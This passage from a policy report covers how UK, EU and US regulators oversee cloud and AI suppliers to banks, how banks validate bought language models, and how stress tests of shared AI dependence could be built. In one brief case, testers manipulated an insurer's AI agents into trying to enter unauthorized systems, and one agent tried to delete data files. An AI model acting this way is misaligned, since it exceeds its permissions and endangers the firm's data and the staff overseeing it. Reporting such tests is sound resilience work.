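In Britain, the Treasury designates providers. The legal test, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, is whether a failure or disruption in the provider's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury consults the provider and the regulators first, and generally acts on the regulators' recommendation.

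The UK's critical third parties (CTP) regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but the first designations took another eighteen months, as HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* recounts. The Treasury designated the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority began overseeing the four on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

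A designated company must assess its own resilience, test it and report serious incidents to the regulators and to the financial firms affected. The regulators can demand documents, commission an expert review or open an investigation. They cannot fine the company, but they can criticise it publicly and restrict or forbid its services to financial firms. They seem unlikely to forbid Amazon's cloud service, since a ban would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent. The threat would be more believable against a supplier that banks could replace, but such a supplier is less likely to meet the test for designation.

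In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July list met the request for cloud providers but not for AI providers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, so the regime does reach AI developers to some extent. But the Treasury designated particular subsidiaries for the services they provide to finance, and a Google Cloud company is not the laboratory that trains Google's Gemini models.

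### The American power to examine vendors

The Bank Service Company Act lets federal regulators examine certain services that another company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and "similar functions". Regulators have long applied the act to data processing. It plausibly covers a model that checks payments or sorts loan files for a bank, but it less clearly covers one that only drafts marketing copy.

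The regulators don't have to designate a company first. A bank must tell its regulator about a covered service within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. The act applies to services that a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise", so regulators could argue that it covers a developer two or three companies away from the bank in the supply chain. The developer could reply that it sells a general-purpose tool and performs no service for any particular bank. Regulators keep their examinations of vendors confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator has ever made this argument to an AI developer.

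The act sets no fine for an independent vendor that refuses. Regulators would have to use their general enforcement powers or press the bank to change suppliers. Incident reports also reach regulators indirectly, through the banks. Under a 2021 rule, a vendor must tell its bank customers about a serious disruption, and a bank has 36 hours to tell its regulator about a serious incident of its own. The federal regulator of credit unions has no power to examine vendors.

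| Route | Who authorities can reach | What they can demand | Incident reports | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Designated providers, and others through banks' contracts for important functions | Documents, contracts, audit reports, inspections | Firms report major incidents, and the overseer can ask for the provider's own reports | Daily fine of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months |
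| Critical third parties regime (Britain) | Companies that the Treasury designates | Documents, self-assessments, expert reviews, investigations | Provider reports to regulators and affected firms | Public criticism, or limits on serving financial firms, but no fine |
| Bank Service Company Act (US) | Companies that perform covered services for a bank | Examination as if the bank did the work | Provider tells its bank customers, and banks report their own serious incidents | General enforcement powers, or pressure on the bank |

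### Following one question down the chain

Suppose a bank in the euro area screens payments for fraud with a tool from a software vendor. The vendor uses an AI developer's model, which it accesses through a large cloud company's platform. After the developer updates the model, the bank's supervisor asks whether the new version lets through suspicious payments that the old one stopped, and what the developer's own tests showed.

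The bank has to answer the supervisor's questions. It can answer much of the first by running past cases through the tool and comparing the results, and it can also produce its contract with the vendor. It has nothing to offer on the second question because it has never dealt with the developer.

Fraud screening is probably an important function, so the bank's contract with the vendor should let the bank and its supervisor audit the vendor. The vendor can show them its own tests and tell them when it moved to the new version of the developer's model. It knows about the developer's tests only from what the developer publishes or sends to customers.

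The vendor probably accepted the cloud company's standard terms and has little power to ask for more. But the European authorities have designated the large cloud companies as critical, so the Lead Overseer can demand the cloud company's records, including its agreement with the developer. The records may show which version of the model ran on which day and whether the service failed. They will include the developer's test results only if the developer gave them to the cloud company.

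The right to information stops between the cloud company and the developer. EU rules from 2025 try to extend audit rights to subcontractors that underpin an important function. But the developer may say that it licensed a product to the cloud company and is not a subcontractor, and neither the bank nor the vendor can make it sign anything. The supervisor can ask the developer for information but can't compel an answer. It can, however, compel the bank to limit its use of the tool or stop using it.

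The supervisor would have been in a much better position if the bank had bought the model directly from the developer for the same purpose, because the contract would have had to include a right of audit. A supervisor that cares about such facts therefore has reason to ask both which models a bank uses and how it buys them.

### What a bank should do without the answer

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation dated 10 June, lists twelve practices for financial firms, the last of which covers outside suppliers. The board recommends contracts that give the firm rights to access, audit and information, and set out how it can leave. Several firms may share the cost of one audit. The board also suggests using what developers already produce, such as certificates from outside auditors and model cards, which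 describe a model's data, uses and limitations.

The board concedes that developers generally don't write these documents for finance, so a model card may describe how a model works but not how a bank can safely connect it to its own systems. The board proposes that firms, authorities and developers write versions for the financial sector.

If a bank still can't get enough information, the board advises it to compensate with its own controls. It can test the model more before using it, limit it to low-risk work at first, monitor it more closely or get the supplier to accept liability. The board calls this "sub-optimal". If nothing reduces the risk enough, the bank may decide not to use the model. Some large international banks already have contracts that require suppliers to notify them of changes, and they read suppliers' release notes to catch AI features the bank hasn't approved.

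The board also wants banks that use outside AI for important and risky work to plan for losing it, by lining up another provider or being able to do the job by hand. It suggests that these banks ask a developer how it has tested its ability to cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy. This is a good question, and a developer could answer it without revealing anything dangerous.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the board kept the practices voluntary in the final version and added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. In one of its cases, testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer tested the agents in its own setting, which a bank can also do without the developer's help.

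### Are the existing rules enough?

The European Supervisory Authorities call DORA and the EU's AI Act a "solid foundation" for handling the risks from highly capable models. The European Central Bank also considers DORA's requirements still valid, because it thinks AI speeds up and enlarges familiar cyber risks without creating entirely new ones. If that is right, banks mostly need to do what the law already demands, but sooner. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the July statement puts no new legal duties on AI providers, though it shows them what supervisors will expect of their customers.

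Industry prefers the current approach. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body, asked the Financial Stability Board to keep its practices principles-based and technology-neutral. GFMA (2026) was particularly concerned that authorities might turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. The concern is reasonable because a detailed rule written for the chatbots of 2024 would fit the agents of 2026 badly, and a small bank could spend more on documenting a low-risk tool than the tool is worth.

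The British committee that wanted AI providers designated takes the other side, as do the US state attorneys general who, Pape reported, want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies. The ESRB is harder to place because it describes DORA as a comprehensive framework for financial firms to manage their technology risks, but doesn't think firms can contain the systemic risk by themselves. It says a response must also involve AI providers, software makers and open-source maintainers.

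The case for relying on existing rules is strong for a bank's own systems, because supervisors can already make banks patch faster, keep better backups and rehearse a recovery. Anand and colleagues reported that by October the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks on their recovery plans. The case for using these rules to get facts about models is weak, because putting more pressure on a bank doesn't give it more power over its supplier. The Financial Stability Board has had to advise banks on what to do when a supplier won't provide enough information.

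If AI developers were designated, British regulators could require a company such as Anthropic to report incidents and show that the service it sells to banks is resilient. But the regime is aimed at the services a provider supplies to the financial sector (HM Treasury, 2024), and a developer's tests of how well an unreleased model breaks into networks have little to do with those services. Regulators would learn more about banks' dependence on a model but might learn nothing about what attackers could do with its successor.

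## How does a bank check a model it did not build?

Banks bought models from other companies long before language models existed. A lender may depend on an outside firm's credit score or tool for spotting suspicious payments without seeing how it works. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing the risks of models. In April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which does not cover generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). A bank that buys a language model can still use much of the guidance's method, but some steps need facts that only the developer has.

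### The method in the guidance

Model risk is the chance of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused, a definition close to the one the Federal Reserve gave in 2011. Even an accurate model can be risky if it is misused. For example, a score that predicts missed credit-card payments well may predict mortgage repayment poorly.

The 2011 definition of a model covered almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates. The agencies have since narrowed it to "complex" methods, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The new definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

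SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes banks commonly keeping an inventory of the models they use or are developing. A bank then judges each model's materiality, or how much it matters to the bank, by the model's purpose and how heavily the bank's decisions rely on its output. The bank might measure that reliance by the size of a loan portfolio. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement is generally more material. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it material.

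The more important models need "effective challenge", the agencies' term for criticism by subject experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

Validation has three parts. The conceptual soundness review checks whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. For a credit model, a validator might ask whether the developers had any data from a recession. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. If the model gave each borrower in a group a 2% chance of default, the validator checks whether about 2% of them defaulted. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model's predictions are still accurate after interest rates rise or the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer.

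In 2011 the agencies wanted banks to review each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no schedule. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to a smaller bank with many complex models. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set no asset threshold in 2011, and the FDIC set one of only $1 billion when it adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017. Small banks are probably the most likely to buy their models, so the advice on vendors may not reach many of the banks that could use it.

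SR 26-2 is also non-binding: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act if a bank manages model risk so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe.

### When the vendor keeps its method secret

The agencies accept that parts of a vendor's model may be proprietary, so a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for its own model, but they hold that the principles still apply. They consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, monitor its results, and document any changes the bank makes to suit its business. They don't explain how a bank can understand development data that the vendor won't share.

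The 2011 guidance was more demanding. It called on banks to get evidence from vendors about how they had developed their models, and to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The new text does not explicitly require such plans, and Sullivan & Cromwell advise banks that depend significantly on outside models to consider this change carefully. Eight weeks after the agencies made the change, the US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer.

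Vendors may also argue that the guidance does not apply to them. In *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products*, the security company Proofpoint told its bank customers that its products fell outside SR 11-7's validation requirements because it does not build financial models. An AI developer could have made the same argument for a general-purpose model, but a footnote now makes that unnecessary.

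### Footnote 3

The third footnote of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that gives each payment a fraud score. It does not cover a language model that reads the same payments and writes a note on the suspicious ones. The agencies leave a bank to choose its controls for such tools through its general risk management.

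In April, the agencies promised to issue a request for information about such tools "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance. The OCC repeated the plan in a later risk report, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December, almost eight months after promising it.

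On 4 November the OCC, acting on its own, issued a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong and how much authority the system has. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

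The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that certain model-risk principles "may be instructive" for such systems. A bank may need to adapt those principles because the systems can give different answers to the same question and vendors may update them continuously. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

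### Validating a language model bought as a service

Suppose a bank pays a developer for access to a general-purpose language model and uses it to answer customers' questions about account fees. The bank's software sends the model each question with the current list of fees, and the model writes a reply.

Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to check. A validator can read the equation in a simple credit model and ask whether each variable belongs there, but would learn nothing from reading the billions of numerical settings in a language model. The agencies concede that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, which help explain a model's output, or to compare the model with others. The bank can make that comparison by asking a rival model the same questions. It can also review everything it built around the model, including the model's instructions,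 the fee list and the rule for passing a customer to a human.

The bank would need the developer to supply a summary of the training data and the results of the developer's own tests. The training data matters more for some jobs than for others. For fee questions, the bank mostly needs to know whether the model sticks to the list it receives. If the model helped assess loan applications, the bank would have much more reason to worry about bias in the training data.

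Outcomes analysis is easier because the bank knows its own fees, so staff can mark each reply in a sample right or wrong. They should ask some questions several times, since one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next. It is harder if the model summarises complaints, because two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a summary is fair. In either case, a list of known failures from the developer would help. If other customers had found that the model misreads long tables, the bank could test it on long tables straight away, whereas a random sample of questions might contain none.

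To monitor the model, the bank can rerun a fixed set of questions every day and track corrections and complaints. A sudden rise in errors would show that something had changed, but not whether the developer had altered the model or customers had started asking different questions. The bank therefore needs the developer to notify it of model changes, preferably in advance and with test results for both versions.

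| Part of validation | What the bank can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Review its own instructions, documents and safeguards, and compare the model with a rival | Summary of training data and results of development tests |
| Outcomes analysis | Check a sample of replies against the right answers | Known failures, including those other customers found |
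| Ongoing monitoring | Rerun fixed questions and track complaints | Notice of changes, with results for the old and new versions |

Effective challenge is also somewhat weaker. The bank's experts can get the bank to rewrite the model's instructions, narrow its use or stop using it, but they have no authority to make the developer fix it.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Even if the bank's staff check the model's replies to 3,000 questions and find no errors, the model may still make errors too rare to have turned up.

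If the model fails on a fraction p of questions, the chance that it answers n independent questions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with that result, the bank conventionally solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the rate at which the model would have no failures only 5% of the time. When n is large, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

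A bank that answers a million fee questions a year could therefore be giving nearly 1,000 wrong answers, and its test results would still be consistent with that. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 clean tests. If one of the 3,000 tests failed, the upper bound would rise to about 1 in 630.

These figures hold only if the test is good. If staff wrote 300 questions and reworded each one ten times, the evidence might be closer to that from 300 tests than 3,000, and the upper limit on the error rate would be closer to 1 in 100. If reviewers miss half of all errors, finding none supports only an error rate "below 1 in 500". The questions must also resemble those that customers will ask. A sample from last spring contains nothing about an account the bank launched in the autumn, and ordinary questions show little about how the model responds to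 someone trying to trick it.

The bound also applies only to the version that the bank tested. An updated version might be better on average but worse on overdrafts, and the old result can't rule that out. At five minutes a reply, checking 3,000 replies takes 250 hours. If the developer updated the model every month, one full-time reviewer would never catch up. The bank could have a second model mark the replies, but it would have to validate that model too. If the developer gave advance notice and described what had changed, the bank could at least start with the questions most likely to be affected.

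### Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement is aimed at firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, so it too leaves out most small banks. But its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, which can cover a language model's text. The PRA also expects a bank to satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standards. This expectation is stricter than the American text and difficult to meet if the developer won't share its evidence.

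Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, has issued a guideline, E-23, that takes effect in May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Firms can adjust their checks to their size and the risk involved. Neither country's guidance gives a bank the power to make a developer answer its questions.

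### Was it right to leave generative AI out?

One argument for the exclusion is that the agencies wrote the guidance for methods that produce quantitative estimates, not for systems that produce text such as a paragraph about overdraft fees. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology may be changing too quickly for any fixed framework, and that the agencies recognise in the new guidance that not using models carries risk, as does using bad ones. Banks' general duties still apply, and examiners already ask about these systems. Harker (2026) similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use even though the agencies did not issue AI rules.

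American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, however, says that bankers must now sort out many of their AI concerns themselves. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had urged regulators to clarify how their guidance on models and vendors applied to AI, and said that the guidance's principles should apply. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

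The speed of change is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but a weaker reason to exclude generative AI from SR 26-2, which contains hardly any. Most of its non-binding principles apply fairly easily to language models. The agencies could have included generative AI and said which parts needed adapting, as the OCC later did for its examiners. Still, the exclusion probably does less harm than its critics fear. Putting language models back in scope would give banks a better reason to ask developers for test results, but developers could still refuse.

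Guidance on vendors may eventually matter more. In September the agencies proposed a new version of their third-party risk guidance, which would cover AI bought as a service. It too is principles-based and non-binding, and comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

### Why checking every bank doesn't measure the system's risk

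Suppose fifty banks use the same version of the same model for fee questions, and each runs 3,000 tests without a failure. Each can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If they pooled their results, they would have 150,000 tests and could claim a rate below 1 in 50,000, provided the questions were independent and the banks used the model in the same way. But the pooled figure is still an average, so a supervisor couldn't use it to judge whether the remaining errors would be scattered through the year or would reach all fifty banks on the morning after an update.

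Materiality has the same limit, because each bank judges how much a model matters to its own business. All fifty could reasonably call the model immaterial even if millions of customers depended on it. SR 26-2 advises a bank to look at risks its models share, such as common data or assumptions, but only within that bank. The OCC's November framework doesn't require a bank to add up its AI risks.

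Banks know they share suppliers. Independent Banker's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* describes their "structural dependence" on a small number of providers. The FDIC is working with trade groups on an independent body that would help certify whether vendors meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Such a body could spare hundreds of banks from repeating the same checks, and developers might show the body evidence they would never show a small bank. A supervisor would still have to collect data from every bank to learn how many would be in trouble if a certified model failed.

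## What data would a stress test of banks' dependence on AI require?

Every year the Federal Reserve runs a stress test that estimates how much large US banks would lose in the same severe recession, which helps regulators see how many would be in trouble at once. A test of banks' dependence on AI could use much of this method, but it would also need information that only AI developers have about the models banks share.

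### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

The Fed writes a hypothetical recession and applies it to every bank in its stress test, which covers 32 large banks in 2026. In the 2026 scenario, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), US unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%.

The Fed also needs to know what each bank owns and earns. Bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets must file a set of standard reports called the FR Y-14, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Capital Assessments and Stress Testing Reports*.

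| Report | Frequency | What the bank reports |
|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14M | Monthly | Detailed data on loans, such as mortgages and credit cards |
| FR Y-14Q | Quarterly | Classes of assets, trading positions, capital, and revenue before losses on loans |
| FR Y-14A | Annual | The bank's own projections of losses, income and capital in each scenario, and how it made them |

The Fed puts these data through its own models. For a group of loans, the basic calculation multiplies the amount lent by the share of borrowers who default and by the share of each defaulted loan that the bank fails to recover. If a bank has $10 billion in mortgages, 6% of them default and the bank loses 30% of each, it loses $180 million. The Fed sets the losses against the bank's revenue to see how much capital would remain, and partly bases large banks' capital requirements on the results. It publishes a summary of the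 results but not the banks' detailed filings.

Banks fill in the same forms with the same definitions, so the Fed can compare a mortgage in Ohio with one in Texas even if different banks made them. It collects the data repeatedly, so it can see a bank's risks grow between tests. It also doesn't have to trust a bank's own projection, because it can calculate one itself.

The Fed is making its stress test more open. In October 2025 it asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025). GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that the board voted 6–1 to do so, and that critics feared banks would game the test. A bank that knew the models could, for example, buy assets whose risks they understate. The Fed issued the final 2026 scenarios in February, with supporting models and data. It also voted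 to leave banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027 while it continued the overhaul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026).

### What regulators have learned from cyber stress tests

Several European authorities have run stress tests that simulate a cyberattack instead of a recession. In these tests the attack has already succeeded, and banks explain how they would keep working and recover. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) compares three of these tests and explains how they differ from the Fed's. No single number, such as capital, measures how well a bank copes with an attack. Most of the answers are descriptions, and banks usually don't pass or fail.

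The ECB (2024) tested 109 banks between January and July 2024. In its scenario, every preventive measure failed and an attack severely affected the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. Supervisors also visited 28 of them and required those banks to carry out an actual IT recovery and prove that it had worked.

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It said banks should be able to meet their own recovery targets, properly assess their dependence on critical suppliers and estimate their losses from an attack. A regulator asking about dependence on AI would rely on banks to make the same kinds of estimate.

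The test also seems to have led banks to spend more on cyber security, even though it had no effect on their capital requirements and the ECB published no results for individual banks. *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses confidential data on 109 banks from 2019 to 2024. After the ECB announced the test, banks' investment in cyber security rose by around 45%. Banks that had been investing too little for their level of risk raised their investment by around 80% relative to the others.

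The 45% figure is hard to interpret because nearly every bank that the ECB supervises directly took the test, which leaves few untested banks for comparison, and growing threats might have led banks to spend more anyway. There is better evidence on the banks that had been underinvesting. Those that supervisors examined closely responded most, while those that got less attention changed little. A first AI stress test might therefore do some good even if its measurements were poor.

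Denmark's financial supervisor came closer to testing the loss of a shared supplier, in an exercise with four banks and three data centres. In the scenario, customers first saw the wrong amounts entering and leaving their accounts. Then an attack hit a company that ran critical IT operations, and the supervisor told the banks that the company would need about a week to restore the systems. The banks weren't allowed to assume that they could do this themselves. One lesson the supervisor published was to make conservative assumptions about recovery time. The same exercise would work with few changes if the supplier were an AI developer.

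The Bank of England is more interested in how trouble spreads. In 2022 it asked firms that provide or use a retail payment system what they would do if something corrupted the payment data. Firms could adapt the scenario to their own business and systems as long as they kept it equally severe. This made the exercise more realistic for each firm but the answers harder to compare.

In 2024 the Bank moved on to wholesale payments, the large transfers between financial institutions. Firms considered a suspected attack on the settlement of transactions, then a confirmed one, then a longer one. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that firms modelled the scenario well but did not fully understand how the effects could lead to financial instability. A bank that disconnects from a payment system to protect itself may leave other banks waiting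 for money they need. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) adds that firms may be unable to move complex wholesale payments to another provider.

An AI test would need to cover many banks, as the ECB's does, to find those with the weakest fallbacks. It would also need to examine how one firm's decisions affect the rest, as the Bank of England's does. Combining the two would take a lot of time and staff. Baudino notes that either kind of test takes months and many specialists, at both the authorities and the banks.

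### British plans for AI stress tests

In January 2026, the British Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that such tests are valuable but did not promise a separate one. She wrote that the Bank was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also studying how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, and working on simulations of AI trading agents to learn when they might all buy or sell together.

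Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, and the Bank has since made its plans more definite. In April it launched a 2026 test of disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties, with findings due in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page. In November it confirmed that its 2027 test would include threats from frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents.

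These plans meet much of what the committee wanted, though it asked about market shocks and the 2027 test covers cyber incidents. Neither kind of test would show what happens when banks lose a model they rely on. The 2026 cloud test comes closest, and the Bank could reuse its design.

### Ten banks and one provider

Take ten banks, each with a 1% chance in any year that its AI model will fail and stop an important service. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least eight banks fail in the same year is

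P(at least 8) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10−k), for k = 8, 9 and 10.

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks out of ten. Nearly all of the total comes from k = 8. There are 45 ways to choose eight banks, and the chance that all eight in a given group fail is 0.01^8, or 1 in 10^16. The sum is about 4.4 in 10^15, or once in 230 trillion years.

Now suppose eight of the ten banks use the same provider, which has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and none of the eight has a fallback. The chance that at least eight banks fail in the same year is about 1%, or once a century. Each bank's own risk is still 1%, so the expected number of failures is still 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year. A regulator that asked each bank for its own risk and added up the answers would get 0.1 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, it has to know which banks share a provider.

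A stress test also needs data on the banks' fallbacks. If each of the eight banks has a fallback that works half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all eight lose the service falls from 1 in 100 a year to 0.01 × 0.5^8, or about 1 in 25,600. But if all eight plan to switch to the same second provider, and it can't take them all at once, much of that protection disappears, even if each plan would work for one bank alone.

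### What banks and developers would have to report

A regulator could get five of the necessary facts from banks and four from developers.

| Reported by | Field | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Function | The service that uses the model, and how much work the model does each day |
| Bank | Model | Its name and version, including any model inside bought software |
| Bank | Provider | The developer, and any cloud or software company in between |
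| Bank | Fallback | What would replace the model, how much of the work it could do, and when the bank last tested it |
| Bank | Time to switch | Hours or days from losing the model to handling normal volumes without it |
| Developer | Customers by sector | How many banks use each version, directly or, where the developer knows, through other companies |
| Developer | Shared infrastructure | The data centres and cloud companies that each model depends on |
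| Developer | Outage history | The start, length and cause of each outage, and how many customers it affected |
| Developer | Withdrawal plans | Retirement dates, the notice customers will get, and the reasons the developer might suspend a model without notice |

A regulator could use these fields to make a calculation much like the Fed's for mortgages. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen a million payments a day for fraud. Its fallback can screen 70% of them, and it needs three days to switch to another model. If the first model is unavailable for five days, the bank falls behind by 300,000 payments a day for three days, leaving a backlog of 900,000. The regulator could repeat the calculation for every bank on that model and estimate the total number of delayed payments. It could then count how many banks had named the same replacement and ask that model's developer whether it had enough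 capacity.

The answers would be useful only if banks used the same definitions. Firms already apply the label "third-party" differently, so even simple fields would need careful wording. When reporting how long a switch would take, one bank might count the time until it signs a new contract, another until the new model answers its first question, and a third until its own staff have validated the model. The regulator would also want to know whether a figure came from a rehearsal or a guess.

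Regulators would also have to collect data more often. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey firms' use of AI every two years, and a developer can replace a model several times between surveys. Quarterly reports, with immediate notice when a bank changes the model behind an important service, would probably be enough. Most banks won't change their fraud model often enough to need monthly reports, which make sense for loans because banks make new ones constantly.

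The FR Y-14's $100 billion threshold would leave out small banks, which may be among the most exposed. A small bank could list its most important models, its providers and its fallbacks on a shorter form. In the EU, the register of technology contracts could supply some of the providers' names.

Developers would mostly have to volunteer their part of the information. The Bank of England plans to invite institutions it doesn't regulate to join its tests as observers and advisers. An AI developer could take part on those terms, bring its outage records and explain how it would restore service, but it could also decline.

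### Which disaster to test

The ESRB's July report illustrates the risks from frontier AI with three hypothetical scenarios. In each, attackers use AI against the financial system.

In the mildest scenario, organised criminals attack smaller banks, other financial firms and companies that hold crypto-assets. The authorities have to wind up or restructure one bank, and some crypto companies go bankrupt. Worried customers of small banks move their deposits to larger ones, and rating agencies later downgrade the smaller institutions. An ordinary stress test would suit this scenario, since regulators already collect data on deposits and can calculate how much money a bank could afford to lose, though they would have to guess how many customers would leave.

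In another scenario, agents of highly capable states get into the systems of most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months and stay there to steal information. Banks notice oddities but mostly put them down to system noise. Payments still go through, so a recovery test would have little to measure. A regulator could learn more by hiring testers to break into banks' live systems and seeing whether anybody notices.

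The most severe scenario is also the best candidate for a cyber stress test. In it, a state obtains a powerful model, uses it to break into payment, clearing and settlement systems, and disrupts them all at once while spreading false information to frighten the public. It also leaks the model so that criminals can attack too. A regulator would need to know which payments banks could safely delay, how they would make the rest, and how soon each system could restart. The test would also have to include the operators of those systems. The regulator would need developers to report how well the model performs against defended networks, so that it could judge how many systems attackers could plausibly hit at once.

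None of the three scenarios begins with the failure of a model that banks use. A test of dependence would need a fourth, in which the most widely used model becomes unavailable for two weeks without notice and its main rival restricts new customers. Similar events occurred in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models and OpenAI restricted a new one. This scenario would test whether banks can replace a model. A variant could test whether they can also detect a faulty one, by leaving the model running after an update that causes errors banks take several days to notice.

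### How far the comparison with loans holds

Lenders have records of how borrowers behaved in earlier recessions, and the Fed can use them to estimate how many mortgages would default if unemployment reached 10%. Banks have used generative AI for only a few years, and the June suspension came too soon after the models' release to show how losing an established model would affect them.

There is too little history to say how likely a long failure is. If a developer has gone three years without one, the calculation that banks use for clean test results, (1 − p)^3 = 0.05, gives an upper limit of about 63% on the annual probability. The 1% in the ten-bank example is therefore only an assumption.

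A stress test can still work without that number because it estimates what would happen if the model failed. The Fed doesn't need to know the chance of the recession in its scenario either, only how that recession would affect loans. For an AI test, regulators would need to know how losing a model would affect banks' services. Rehearsals could supply some of that evidence. A regulator could have a sample of banks switch off a model for a day under controlled conditions, much as the ECB had 28 banks carry out a recovery, and compare the results with the banks' predictions.

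Turning the results into a single sum of money too soon would be a mistake. Baudino reports that estimates of the losses from cyberattacks have been only modest. But serious attacks are rare, victims don't always disclose the damage, and indirect losses are especially hard to estimate. Delayed payments and days without service are cruder measures, but a bank can check them in a rehearsal.

Attackers are a bigger problem for comparing results from year to year. Unlike a recession, an attacker adapts to banks' preparations and looks for whatever they have missed. If regulators tested the same attack every year, banks would get better at surviving it and attackers would try something else. Regulators should therefore change the attack from one test to the next. They can keep the definitions of providers, fallbacks and switching times the same, so they can still see whether banks are becoming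 more dependent on a few models.

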